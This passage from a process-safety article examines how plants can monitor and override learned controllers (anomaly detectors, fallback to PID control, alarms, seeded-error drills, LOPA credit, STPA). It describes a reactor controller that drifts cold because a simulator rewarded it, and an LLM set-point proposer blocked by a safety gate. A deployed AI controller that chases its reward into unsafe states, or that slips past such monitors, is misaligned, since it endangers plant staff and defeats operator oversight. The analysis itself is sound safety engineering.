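According to the Indian standard's text, simple bounds are unlikely to find gaps in the training data when there are many inputs. For example, the training data might include drum inflows of 65 m³ an hour only in summer, when the feed is warm. An inflow of 65 m³ an hour with feed at 10 °C would be inside both ranges, even though the combination is missing from the training data. Statistical anomaly detectors look for such cases by learning how the inputs normally vary together.

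These detectors don't help with errors in familiar conditions. The drum that drains too slowly at an ordinary inflow of 60 m³ an hour doesn't trigger them, and the reactor probably doesn't either. Its controller learned in a simulator that a cold reactor earns a good reward, so it probably spent much of its training with the reactor cold.

Detecting inputs outside the training range is the measure most prone to false alarms. A detector that checks once a minute and wrongly flags one reading in a thousand raises 526 false alarms a year, about ten a week. Even a correctly flagged input may not cause an error, since the network may handle it well. "Input outside training range" therefore makes a poor alarm unless the written response is to switch to conventional control.

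Engineers also cannot rely on the network's own confidence. The standard's drafters note that classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories, often give wrong answers with high confidence. A second network can act as the monitor, but engineers then need to justify its independence, because two networks trained on the same simulator may share its mistakes.

### Return to conventional control

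Any of these monitors can also trigger an automatic switch to the conventional controller. CISA and its partners ask that every process an AI system runs have a fallback to traditional automation or manual operation, with thresholds for when to use it.

Switching the drum to the PID controller is easy. The controller starts from the present valve position and brings the level back to 2 m. The operator no longer has to act, so there is no operator response to credit unless the switch fails and an alarm alerts the operator.

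For the reactor, the same switch could cause the accident. With the contents at 70 °C and a set point of 90 °C, the PID controller would cut the cooling while the vessel held 0.79 kmol/m³ of unreacted feed. The reaction could then carry the temperature far past 90 °C before the cooling caught up. A safer sequence holds the reactor at 70 °C, stops the feed for about 40 minutes until the unreacted feed is down to 0.20 kmol/m³, and then warms the contents. The Indian standard's text makes the general point that a monitor has to switch while the backup can still reach a safe state.

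False alarms now reduce production. If each of the 526 false alarms a year put the plant on conventional control for four hours, the plant would run that way 24% of the time.

The table compares the measures on the two errors. Times are measured from the start of the drift, and those for the alarms on the PID gap and the limiter include the alarms' three-hour delays.

| Measure | Drum drained too slowly | Reactor drifting cold | Can the operator be credited for answering? |
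|---|---|---|---|
| High-level or low-temperature alarm | 8 hours | 30 hours, with a limit for each grade | Yes |
| Mass or heat balance | 80 minutes if a flow meter caused the error, otherwise never | 60 hours | Yes |
| Calculated peak temperature | Not applicable | 75 hours | Yes |
| PID controller in parallel | 4 hours | Early, if the recipe gives a set point | Yes, with a delay against surges |
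| Fixed limits on output and rate | Never | Never | No |
| Limit that tightens with the level | 9 hours | Not applicable | Only if the limiter has its own alarm |
| Detector for unfamiliar inputs | Never | Probably never | Only for new conditions, with a set response |
| Automatic return to PID control | When its trigger sounds | When its trigger sounds, but unsafe without a feed stop | Not needed unless the switch fails |

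The times are calculated for hypothetical vessels. The Indian standard describes the methods but gives no detection rates for process plants, so a site would have to measure its own.

### Displays of the controller's aim and predicted path

Engineers already know what a useful display for model predictive control contains. Elnawawi and colleagues plot each variable against its target and limits, and show which variables the controller is holding at their limits. Engineers decide during commissioning which variables should normally be at their limits, so staff have a benchmark for normal operation. Elnawawi and colleagues also found that widely spaced limits compress the trend of a stable variable until it is hard to read, and the drum level has the same problem on a scale of 0 to 4 m.

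Although a policy network has no target to plot, the control system can project the current trend and, one hour into the drum's drift, display "3.2 m in 7 hours". It can also run the network in the simulator to predict what will happen next, which for the reactor would show the temperature heading for 70 °C. If the simulator is wrong, the operator can see the actual readings depart from the prediction.

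A display can't be credited as a safeguard when the operator isn't looking at it, because it doesn't alert anyone. Turning the projection into an alarm would be a mistake on this drum, because the daily surge alone puts the level two hours from 3.2 m. A display can, however, make the response to another alarm more reliable. In the error calculation by Bridges and colleagues, a task that needs mental arithmetic has ten times the error rate of one with a good display. Needing mental arithmetic would raise the probability of failure for a response practised once a year from 0.022 to 0.22, which is too high for any credit.

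There is little direct evidence on whether such measures help operators detect errors. Elnawawi and colleagues demonstrated their plots on industrial examples, which shows how an engineer would use them but not how many errors operators would catch. CISA and its partners recommend exploring tools that explain individual AI decisions, but say it is an open question whether these tools are adequate for industrial control.

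### Troubleshooting guides and drills with seeded errors

A troubleshooting guide helps with an opaque controller mainly by letting operators respond without diagnosing the fault. Bridges and colleagues exclude novel faults from LOPA, and whatever led a network to output 47.5% would usually be a novel fault. For a disagreement alarm, the guide can have operators switch to PID control first, then check the level against the local gauge, and leave diagnosis of the network to the engineers. Review teams can build the guide from the HAZOP table by listing its causes as things to check and its safeguards as things to use. That works only if the table has a row for a controller that errs while its equipment is healthy.

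To test detection, which the index-card drills at the chemical companies didn't do, a drill has to hide the error from the operator. On the training simulator, the instructor sets the learned controller to drain the drum 3 m³ an hour too slowly, starts the session four hours into the drift and gives the operator other work. The instructor records whether and when the operator questions the level before the alarm. Some sessions should contain no error, so that the instructor can also count false reports. Such a drill would be dangerous on the live console, because an operator might act on the real plant in response to an invented trend.

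Showing that the probability of failure is below 0.1, at 95% confidence, takes 29 drills without a miss or 46 with one. A site with 20 operators, each tested once a quarter, would have 80 results in a year. These results will overstate how well operators detect real errors, though, because people detect common failures better than rare ones. An operator who works about 450 hours a quarter would meet a seeded error almost 200 times as often as a real one that occurs once in ten years.

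None of the process-plant studies described so far seeded errors into a learned controller, so nobody yet knows what such drills would find. Some evidence suggests the drills are practical. Bridges and colleagues report that operations staff resisted the index-card tests at first and then welcomed them. The US nuclear regulator already requires plants to test every operator once a year on abnormal procedures.

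### Regular manual operation

The best reason for regular manual operation comes from the tracking experiments by Kessel and Wickens, in which students who had controlled the system by hand were better at noticing when it changed. No experiment shows how many hours of manual operation a plant operator would need each month. Under the practice formula of Bridges and colleagues, going from one practice a year to twelve would cut the error rate by a factor of about 4.4, but the formula covers responses to a known cue.

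Manual operation can also interrupt a drift. If the crew returned the reactor to its recipe temperature every three days, the controller could cool it by at most 12 °C between returns, and the temperature after a loss of cooling would peak at about 104 °C. A weekly return would be too late, because the danger begins after about four and a half days. Each manual return needs the same care with unreacted feed as an automatic one, and manual control introduces its own errors.

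### The 2025 joint guidance and the ISO/IEC work

CISA published the voluntary joint guidance on 3 December 2025 with the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies urge caution with AI systems that directly influence control, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them", and advise sites to limit AI control that has no human in the loop. They also warn that false alarms from AI add to operators' mental load and that staff may lose the skill to run the plant by hand.

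They suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors, including their own senses, but this would miss the errors described here because the other sensors agree in both the drum and the reactor. Their advice to establish a known good state is more useful because it gives the operator an outside standard, such as the recipe temperature. They also propose changes of state that require a person to intervene. For example, the reactor's controller might have to request approval before moving more than 5 °C from the recipe. It would then make a request after 30 hours of drift, but an operator who has approved many harmless requests may approve this one too. Their detailed monitoring example is a maintenance predictor that can only read plant data, so they leave open how to supervise a controller that moves valves.

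The agencies also note that current international AI standards mostly address office and business computing. ISO and IEC are working on standards for industrial use. A technical report they published in January 2024, which India has adopted, describes methods but sets no requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a three-part technical specification, will add requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, the first part covers, among other things, conventional safety functions that keep an AI-run system safe. The parts were still drafts in spring 2026. Voting and comments on the third part, which covers examples, closed on 10 April 2026, according to its ISO/IEC entry, *Artificial Intelligence*.

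For now, a review team can use the 2024 report to classify a learned controller. A controller outside the safety function is Usage Level C if it can still affect that function, for instance by changing how often that function has to act. It is Level D if segregation and limits on its behaviour prevent any such effect. The drum's controller belongs in Level C because its errors cause demands on the high-level alarm. At that level, the report allows only controllers that finished learning before they went into service. The report identifies no adequate set of requirements for a network that cannot be shown by known methods to have the required safety properties.

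## How much credit can a hazard review defend?

Review teams usually enter a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 for the operator without showing what the number covers. The operator has to detect that something is wrong, decide what to do and do it in time, and the equipment has to work as well. With each factor written as a chance of success, the calculation is:

PFD = 1 − (detection × diagnosis × action × equipment)

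Each factor is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so a team can multiply the factors without assuming that the steps are independent. When equipment rarely fails, the overall failure probability is nearly the sum of the equipment's and the operator's failure probabilities.

Logerot asks in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* whether companies do enough to ensure that operator response to an alarm succeeds 90% of the time. Somebody may have disabled or shelved the alarm, and sometimes a second operator has to act. If each operator succeeds 95% of the time, both succeed about 90% of the time, which leaves no allowance for a failed transmitter.

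### One cause in four situations

This example uses a cause that occurs 0.1 times a year. It assumes success probabilities of 0.98 for diagnosis, 0.98 for action, and 0.96 for equipment. The equipment value is based on the transmitter and the feed valve each failing one time in fifty. An operator detects a sounding alarm with probability 0.99. The results of the index-card drills are consistent with the diagnosis and action values but don't prove them.

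The table uses detection probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for an error that triggers no alarm. Participants in the laboratory experiments detected between 25% and 98% of failures that triggered no alarm, and nobody has measured the detection rate for a learned controller on a plant.

| Situation | Detection | PFD | Harmful events a year | One event in | Credit in LOPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
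| Conventional failure, alarm sounds | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 115 years | Tenfold |
| Learned-controller error, no alarm | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.017 | 59 years | None |
| Learned-controller error, no alarm | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.054 | 19 years | None |
| Learned-controller error, no alarm | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.091 | 11 years | None |
| Learned-controller error, separate alarm | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 115 years | Tenfold |
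| Any failure, too little time to respond | Any | 1 | 0.1 | 10 years | None |

The last row follows the method of Bridges and colleagues, who set the chance of failure to 100% when there isn't enough time, however good the training and procedures are.

Detection limits the credit a review can defend, because even with perfect diagnosis, action and equipment, the PFD can't fall below 1 minus the detection probability. At a detection probability of 0.5, the risk reduction is at most twofold. If operators always responded correctly after detection and the equipment never failed, the PFD would fall only from 0.54 to 0.50. Raising the detection probability from 0.5 to 0.6, with everything else unchanged, would lower it to 0.45.

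With these assumptions, detection has to be at least 0.976 to reach a PFD of 0.1, which is hard to achieve even with an alarm. If 2% of the controller's harmful errors never push the alarmed quantity past its limit, detection falls to 0.97 and the layer narrowly fails to qualify for the credit.

A wrong credit also affects the rest of the design. Suppose the company accepts one harmful event in 1,000 years. A team that credits the operator with a tenfold reduction will specify a trip with a PFD of 0.1 to meet that target. If the operator detects the error only one time in ten, the event rate is 0.009 a year, nine times the target. The plant needed a trip with a PFD of 0.01.

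### What the 0.1-a-year figure counts

All these results assume a cause frequency of 0.1 a year, which evidence supports only for conventional loops and which is partly a convention even there. HSE's figure of 10⁻⁵ failures an hour limits what a company may claim for an ordinary control system and doesn't measure how often loops fail.

Most of the 0.1 failures a year are broken sensors and valves. *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure* attributes 99 in 100 failures to parts other than the processor, which leaves the processor only about 0.001 failures a year. Neither rate includes cases where a working processor computes a bad valve opening.

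For hardware, engineers can collect better numbers. The *PDS Data Handbook* (2021), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, gives failure rates based on field experience with safety equipment, and for several sensors and valves it separates the rates by size, measuring principle and process service. Field data can be pooled this way because a pressure transmitter in one plant closely resembles thousands of others, whereas a neural network trained for one distillation tower has no comparable set of similar units to supply failure data.

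A single site can't easily fill the gap with its own failure data. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, warn that 20 years of history at one site may be too short to give a meaningful loop failure rate, and that staff may not count failures they found and corrected before any harm. Even 20 years without a failure would show only that the rate is below 0.15 a year, at 95% confidence. A learned controller would also have to stay unchanged for those 20 years, because retraining changes the system whose failures the site is counting.

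There seems to be no published field failure rate for learned process controllers. The nearest figures are failures per run in simulations. Bo, Yin and Liu (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control*, trained a network to hold a simulated stirred reactor between 345 and 355 K by changing the coolant temperature. They repeated the training 20 times with the same settings and tested each policy on 10,000 episodes of 200 steps. An episode failed if the reactor left the region from which some sequence of coolant settings could still keep it within its limits.

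The policies failed in 0.02% to 13.9% of episodes, with an average of 8.42%. If one episode represented a day of operation, which is an invented conversion, the best policy would fail about once in 14 years and the worst about once a week. The same training procedure would therefore produce controllers with failure rates both above and below 0.1 a year. The real rates could be lower, because the episodes began at random points, some presumably near the edge of the safe region, or higher, because the simulated reactor matched the training model exactly.

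The study also supports the worry about the cold reactor. The safe region covered the whole permitted temperature range but only a narrow band of concentrations, so even at a normal temperature, the concentration could already be one from which no coolant setting could keep the reactor within limits. Bo and colleagues designed a supervisor that checks each action against the safe region before applying it, and it kept the same reactor inside the region for all 10,000 episodes. That result depends on an error-free model and on knowing the concentration, which the reactor's console doesn't show.

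Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, counted errors by a different kind of controller, a large language model that proposed new composition set points for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. A program simulated each proposal 30 minutes ahead and blocked it if it broke any of nine limits. The error rate depended on where the column was running. After a 20% rise in feed, the program blocked none of 120 proposals at the column's usual operating point, but 23 of 120 at a second and 25 of 120 at a third.

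The number of blocked proposals is also a poor measure of dangerous errors. In a larger set of 250 runs, 534 of the 590 interventions occurred where the product specification was exactly at a safety limit. When Rosenthal changed one line of the model's instructions, the model went from abandoning the specification in six runs in ten to doing so in none. A handbook couldn't list a fixed failure rate for the model if one line of text can change the rate that much.

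### Treating the learned controller as one more BPCS loop

A review team can make a reasonable case for keeping the old row and the usual credit. Alarms and trips respond to level, pressure and temperature regardless of what moved the valve, and no controller error can fill the drum faster than a stuck valve does. PID loops also have problems that the 0.1 figure leaves out, such as poor tuning, and companies have credited operators as a safeguard against them for decades. Bridges and colleagues, two of whom helped originate LOPA, put the uncertainty in its input values at a factor of ten either way, so a special allowance for the control algorithm could look like false precision.

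The case for crediting operator detection is strongest where learning only tunes the constants of a PID loop. The survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) describes a PID controller that regulates the flow to a two-tank system while a learning program on a separate computer updates the controller. The operator still has a set point, and a badly tuned loop drifts from it or oscillates. Some of these errors will be too small or slow for an operator to notice, but a deviation alarm on the loop can catch them.

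The case is much weaker for a network that moves the valves itself. Such a controller uses the same kinds of transmitter and valve as the old one, so conventional failures still occur 0.1 times a year, and the network adds its own errors. If those also occur 0.1 times a year and operators detect half of them, the total is 0.009 + 0.054, or 0.063 harmful events a year, seven times the old figure. The new errors would have to occur less than once in 62 years to add no more harmful events than the old failures do. A team can't claim that frequency on its worksheet, because HSE treats any control system claimed to have a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour as safety-related, with the requirements that follow.

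LOPA's coarseness doesn't justify the usual credit either, because lowering the probability of detection from 0.99 to 0.1 raises the PFD tenfold, which is the size of the credit in dispute.

### Crediting only the response to an independent alarm

A review could also strike out "operator notices" and credit the operator only for responding to an alarm that shares at most the processor with the learned controller. For safety-related alarms, EEMUA goes further and recommends an alarm system independent of the process control system, advice that HSE repeats.

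Crediting the operator's response to an alarm, instead of unaided detection of a malfunction, replaces a factor nobody has measured with parts that a site can test. Technicians can check the transmitter and the alarm limit, and supervisors can drill the response. The team doesn't have to predict how the network will go wrong, as long as every harmful error eventually moves the alarmed quantity. Operators also don't have to judge whether a plausible-looking trend is wrong.

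An independent alarm can still sound too late. The reactor's high-temperature alarm at 98 °C could have its own thermometer, cable and processor and would still sound only about 3 minutes before the contents decompose. Requiring independence works only if someone has worked out which measurement gives early warning. A hazard that the controller's designers forgot may also be missing from the alarm list.

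The cause frequency is also still unknown with an alarm. If the network errs once a year instead of once in ten years, a layer with a PFD of 0.1 leaves 0.1 harmful events a year, the same rate as the old controller with no operator. Crediting only the alarm makes the PFD defensible, but the final event rate still depends on an assumed cause frequency.

### Giving no credit, or no probabilities

Companies that give alarms no credit in LOPA can point out that no plant data support the cause frequency or the detection probability for a learned controller, and that a trip does not rely on operator detection. But this approach requires more trips, and each one can shut the plant down by mistake.

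In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), MIT professor Nancy Leveson objects to the calculation itself. She argues that software doesn't wear out or randomly stop working, but causes losses by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that behaviour is unsafe. She traces most software-related losses to wrong or missing requirements. On this view, it makes little sense to ask how many times a year a learned controller fails. Leveson defines risk by how well the plant's controls enforce its safety constraints, where a control may be a device, an operator, a procedure or a management decision.

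Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene after a catalyst change, and the ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst pellets. Everyone believed this was impossible because of earlier tests, but the catalyst's composition had changed since then and nobody had repeated them. The automatic protection worked as designed and closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded.

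The "operator notices" safeguard didn't work at Moerdijk, where no control device had failed. The operators saw alarms and pressure swings but thought they were normal for a start-up, and the console didn't show how fast the temperature was rising. Leveson writes that management seemed to rely on operators seeing something strange and stopping the process, without giving them the information or training to do so.

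The method built on her approach, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the losses to prevent and works through each controller's possible unsafe actions. For the reactor, an analyst would begin with a constraint, such as that a loss of cooling must never carry the contents to 110 °C. In the reactor's numbers, that means:

temperature + 55.6 × unreacted feed < 110 °C

The analyst next asks which controller enforces this constraint and what feedback it has. The learned controller acts on temperature, nobody measures unreacted feed, and the operator sees neither the sum nor its limit. The analyst can find this without estimating any probabilities, and it identifies the missing alarm more directly than the guide word "less" combined with "temperature".

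The evidence for STPA in process plants is limited but relevant. Leveson describes a 2022 comparison on a carbon dioxide removal unit at a fertiliser plant. An expert team did a HAZOP before the unit started operating, and a hydrogen fire occurred later. A second expert team then applied STPA to the same design without knowing about the fire. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed a valve that should have cut off the seal gas when another unit tripped. The STPA team found it with less than half the people and less than half the time. However, this is one plant, Leveson developed STPA, and she says scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

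LOPA's record gives her scepticism some support. Bridges and colleagues recall that nuclear designers calculated a core meltdown risk of one in a million per reactor-year. They count five publicly known meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, roughly 600 times the calculated rate. They conclude that a LOPA result below 10⁻⁴ a year is meaningless, and that users should trust the comparison between design options more than the numbers.

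Software errors do have a frequency. A fixed network gives the same output for the same inputs, but the inputs vary by chance. If the drum's inflow leaves the training range twice a year and the network then errs one time in twenty, it errs 0.1 times a year on average. That frequency exists even though nobody has measured it. A company that adopts Leveson's approach still has to decide whether an alarm is enough for a given constraint or whether to pay for a trip. A rough probability helps more with that choice than her definition of risk does.

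### Where the three views part

The dispute has little practical effect for the drum. Its high-level alarm measures the quantity that causes the harm, leaves 16 minutes even in the worst case, and gets the same tenfold credit whether the team keeps the usual number or requires an independent alarm. Only a company that credits no alarms would add a trip.

For the reactor as first equipped, a team following the usual approach assigns "operator notices" a failure probability of 0.1. A team that credits only independent alarms assigns 1, as does a company that credits no operators. An analyst who follows Leveson records that nothing enforces the constraint. The usual approach and the alarm-only rule agree once the plant adds a suitable alarm, but they disagree about whether the plant may start up the learned controller without one.

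The usual credit would be defensible without an alarm if operators detected a hidden error in about 125 consecutive drills, which would show a detection probability of at least 0.976 at 95% confidence. The laboratory results make that unlikely. Operating records from many learned controllers, with every wrong decision counted, would show how often the cause occurs and would weaken the case for abandoning probabilities. Until someone has such records, the easiest position to defend is to credit only a tested response to an alarm on the harmful quantity, with the cause frequency of 0.1 a year marked as an assumption.

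### Rewriting the reactor's row

The old row for the reactor might list "low temperature" as the deviation, "temperature loop fails" as the cause, and "temperature indication; operator notices" as the safeguard. A team that rewrites the row has to choose which sign the operator is expected to notice, and the more informative sign is harder to credit.

The heat balance calculates unreacted feed directly, but it needs six instruments: flow meters on the coolant and the feed, and thermometers on the coolant inlet, the coolant outlet, the feed and the reactor. If each instrument and the feed valve fails one time in fifty, all seven work at once only 87% of the time. Even with a perfect operator, the layer's PFD would be at least 0.13, so it gets no credit on those figures.

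A low-temperature alarm at 85 °C for the 90 °C grade depends on one thermometer and the feed valve. If the alarm is out of service 1% of the time because people forget to turn it back on after grade changes, the equipment factor falls from 0.96 to 0.95 and the PFD is 0.096, just inside the limit. The heat balance receives no credit but stays in service because it can reveal a contaminant that slows the reaction at a normal temperature.

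The time available to respond depends on how fast the controller can cool the reactor. At 4 °C a day, the contents take 76 hours to fall from 85 °C to about 72 °C, where a loss of cooling becomes dangerous. If engineers limit the controller to 4 °C an hour, the same fall takes about 3 hours, far longer than the 15 minutes the response needs. Without such a limit, the team has no worst-case time to enter in the row.

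Decomposition also requires a power failure while the reactor is cold. Counting this would lower the estimated risk further, but by an amount that depends on the detection the team is trying to justify. Suppose power failures and cold spells each occur 0.1 times a year. If every cold spell ends within a day of becoming dangerous, the two coincide about 0.00003 times a year. If nobody notices until the annual shutdown, half a year later on average, they coincide 0.005 times a year, about 180 times as often. Bridges and colleagues advise against such "time-at-risk" factors unless the plant confirms the state of the system beforehand, and the cautious choice is to assume that the power failure will happen.

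The drills have to show that the operator's failure rate fits within the operator's share of the PFD. With an equipment factor of 0.95, the operator may fail at most about 5% of the time, and it takes 55 drills without a miss to show that. Twenty-nine drills demonstrate only a failure rate below 10%, which would leave no allowance for failures of the thermometer or the valve.

Operators also need to see the finished row in the control room. Pasman and Rogers observe in *HAZOP* that operators usually know little about the HAZOP results for their own plant and sometimes cannot access them. The response below should therefore appear word for word in the troubleshooting guide that opens from the alarm. The labels for credited and uncredited safeguards follow the format that Bridges and colleagues use.

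| Item | Entry for the 90 °C grade |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Low reactor temperature |
| Cause | Learned controller cools the reactor while all equipment works; 0.1 a year, assumed, no field data |
| Consequence | Unreacted feed builds up; below about 72 °C, loss of cooling and feed heats the contents to 110 °C and they decompose |
| Sign | Low-temperature alarm at 85 °C |
| Sensor | Separate thermometer, with no connection shared with the controller |
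| Response | Stop the feed, keep the cooling on, take the controller out of service; do not reheat until the unreacted feed has fallen |
| Time available | 76 hours at 4 °C a day; about 3 hours at the controller's limit of 4 °C an hour |
| Time needed | About 15 minutes |
| Test behind the claim | Yearly test of thermometer, alarm and feed valve; check that the alarm returns after each grade change; 55 simulator drills with a hidden error and no miss, repeated when the controller or the response changes |
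| Credit | Human IPL, PFD 0.1 once the tests are complete; PFD 1 until then |
| Listed without credit | Operator notices the trend; laboratory sample; heat-balance alarm; high-temperature alarm at 98 °C, which leaves 3 minutes |
| Recommendation | Independent trip that stops the feed at 75 °C, with a PFD of 0.01, to bring the result from 0.01 to 0.0001 a year |
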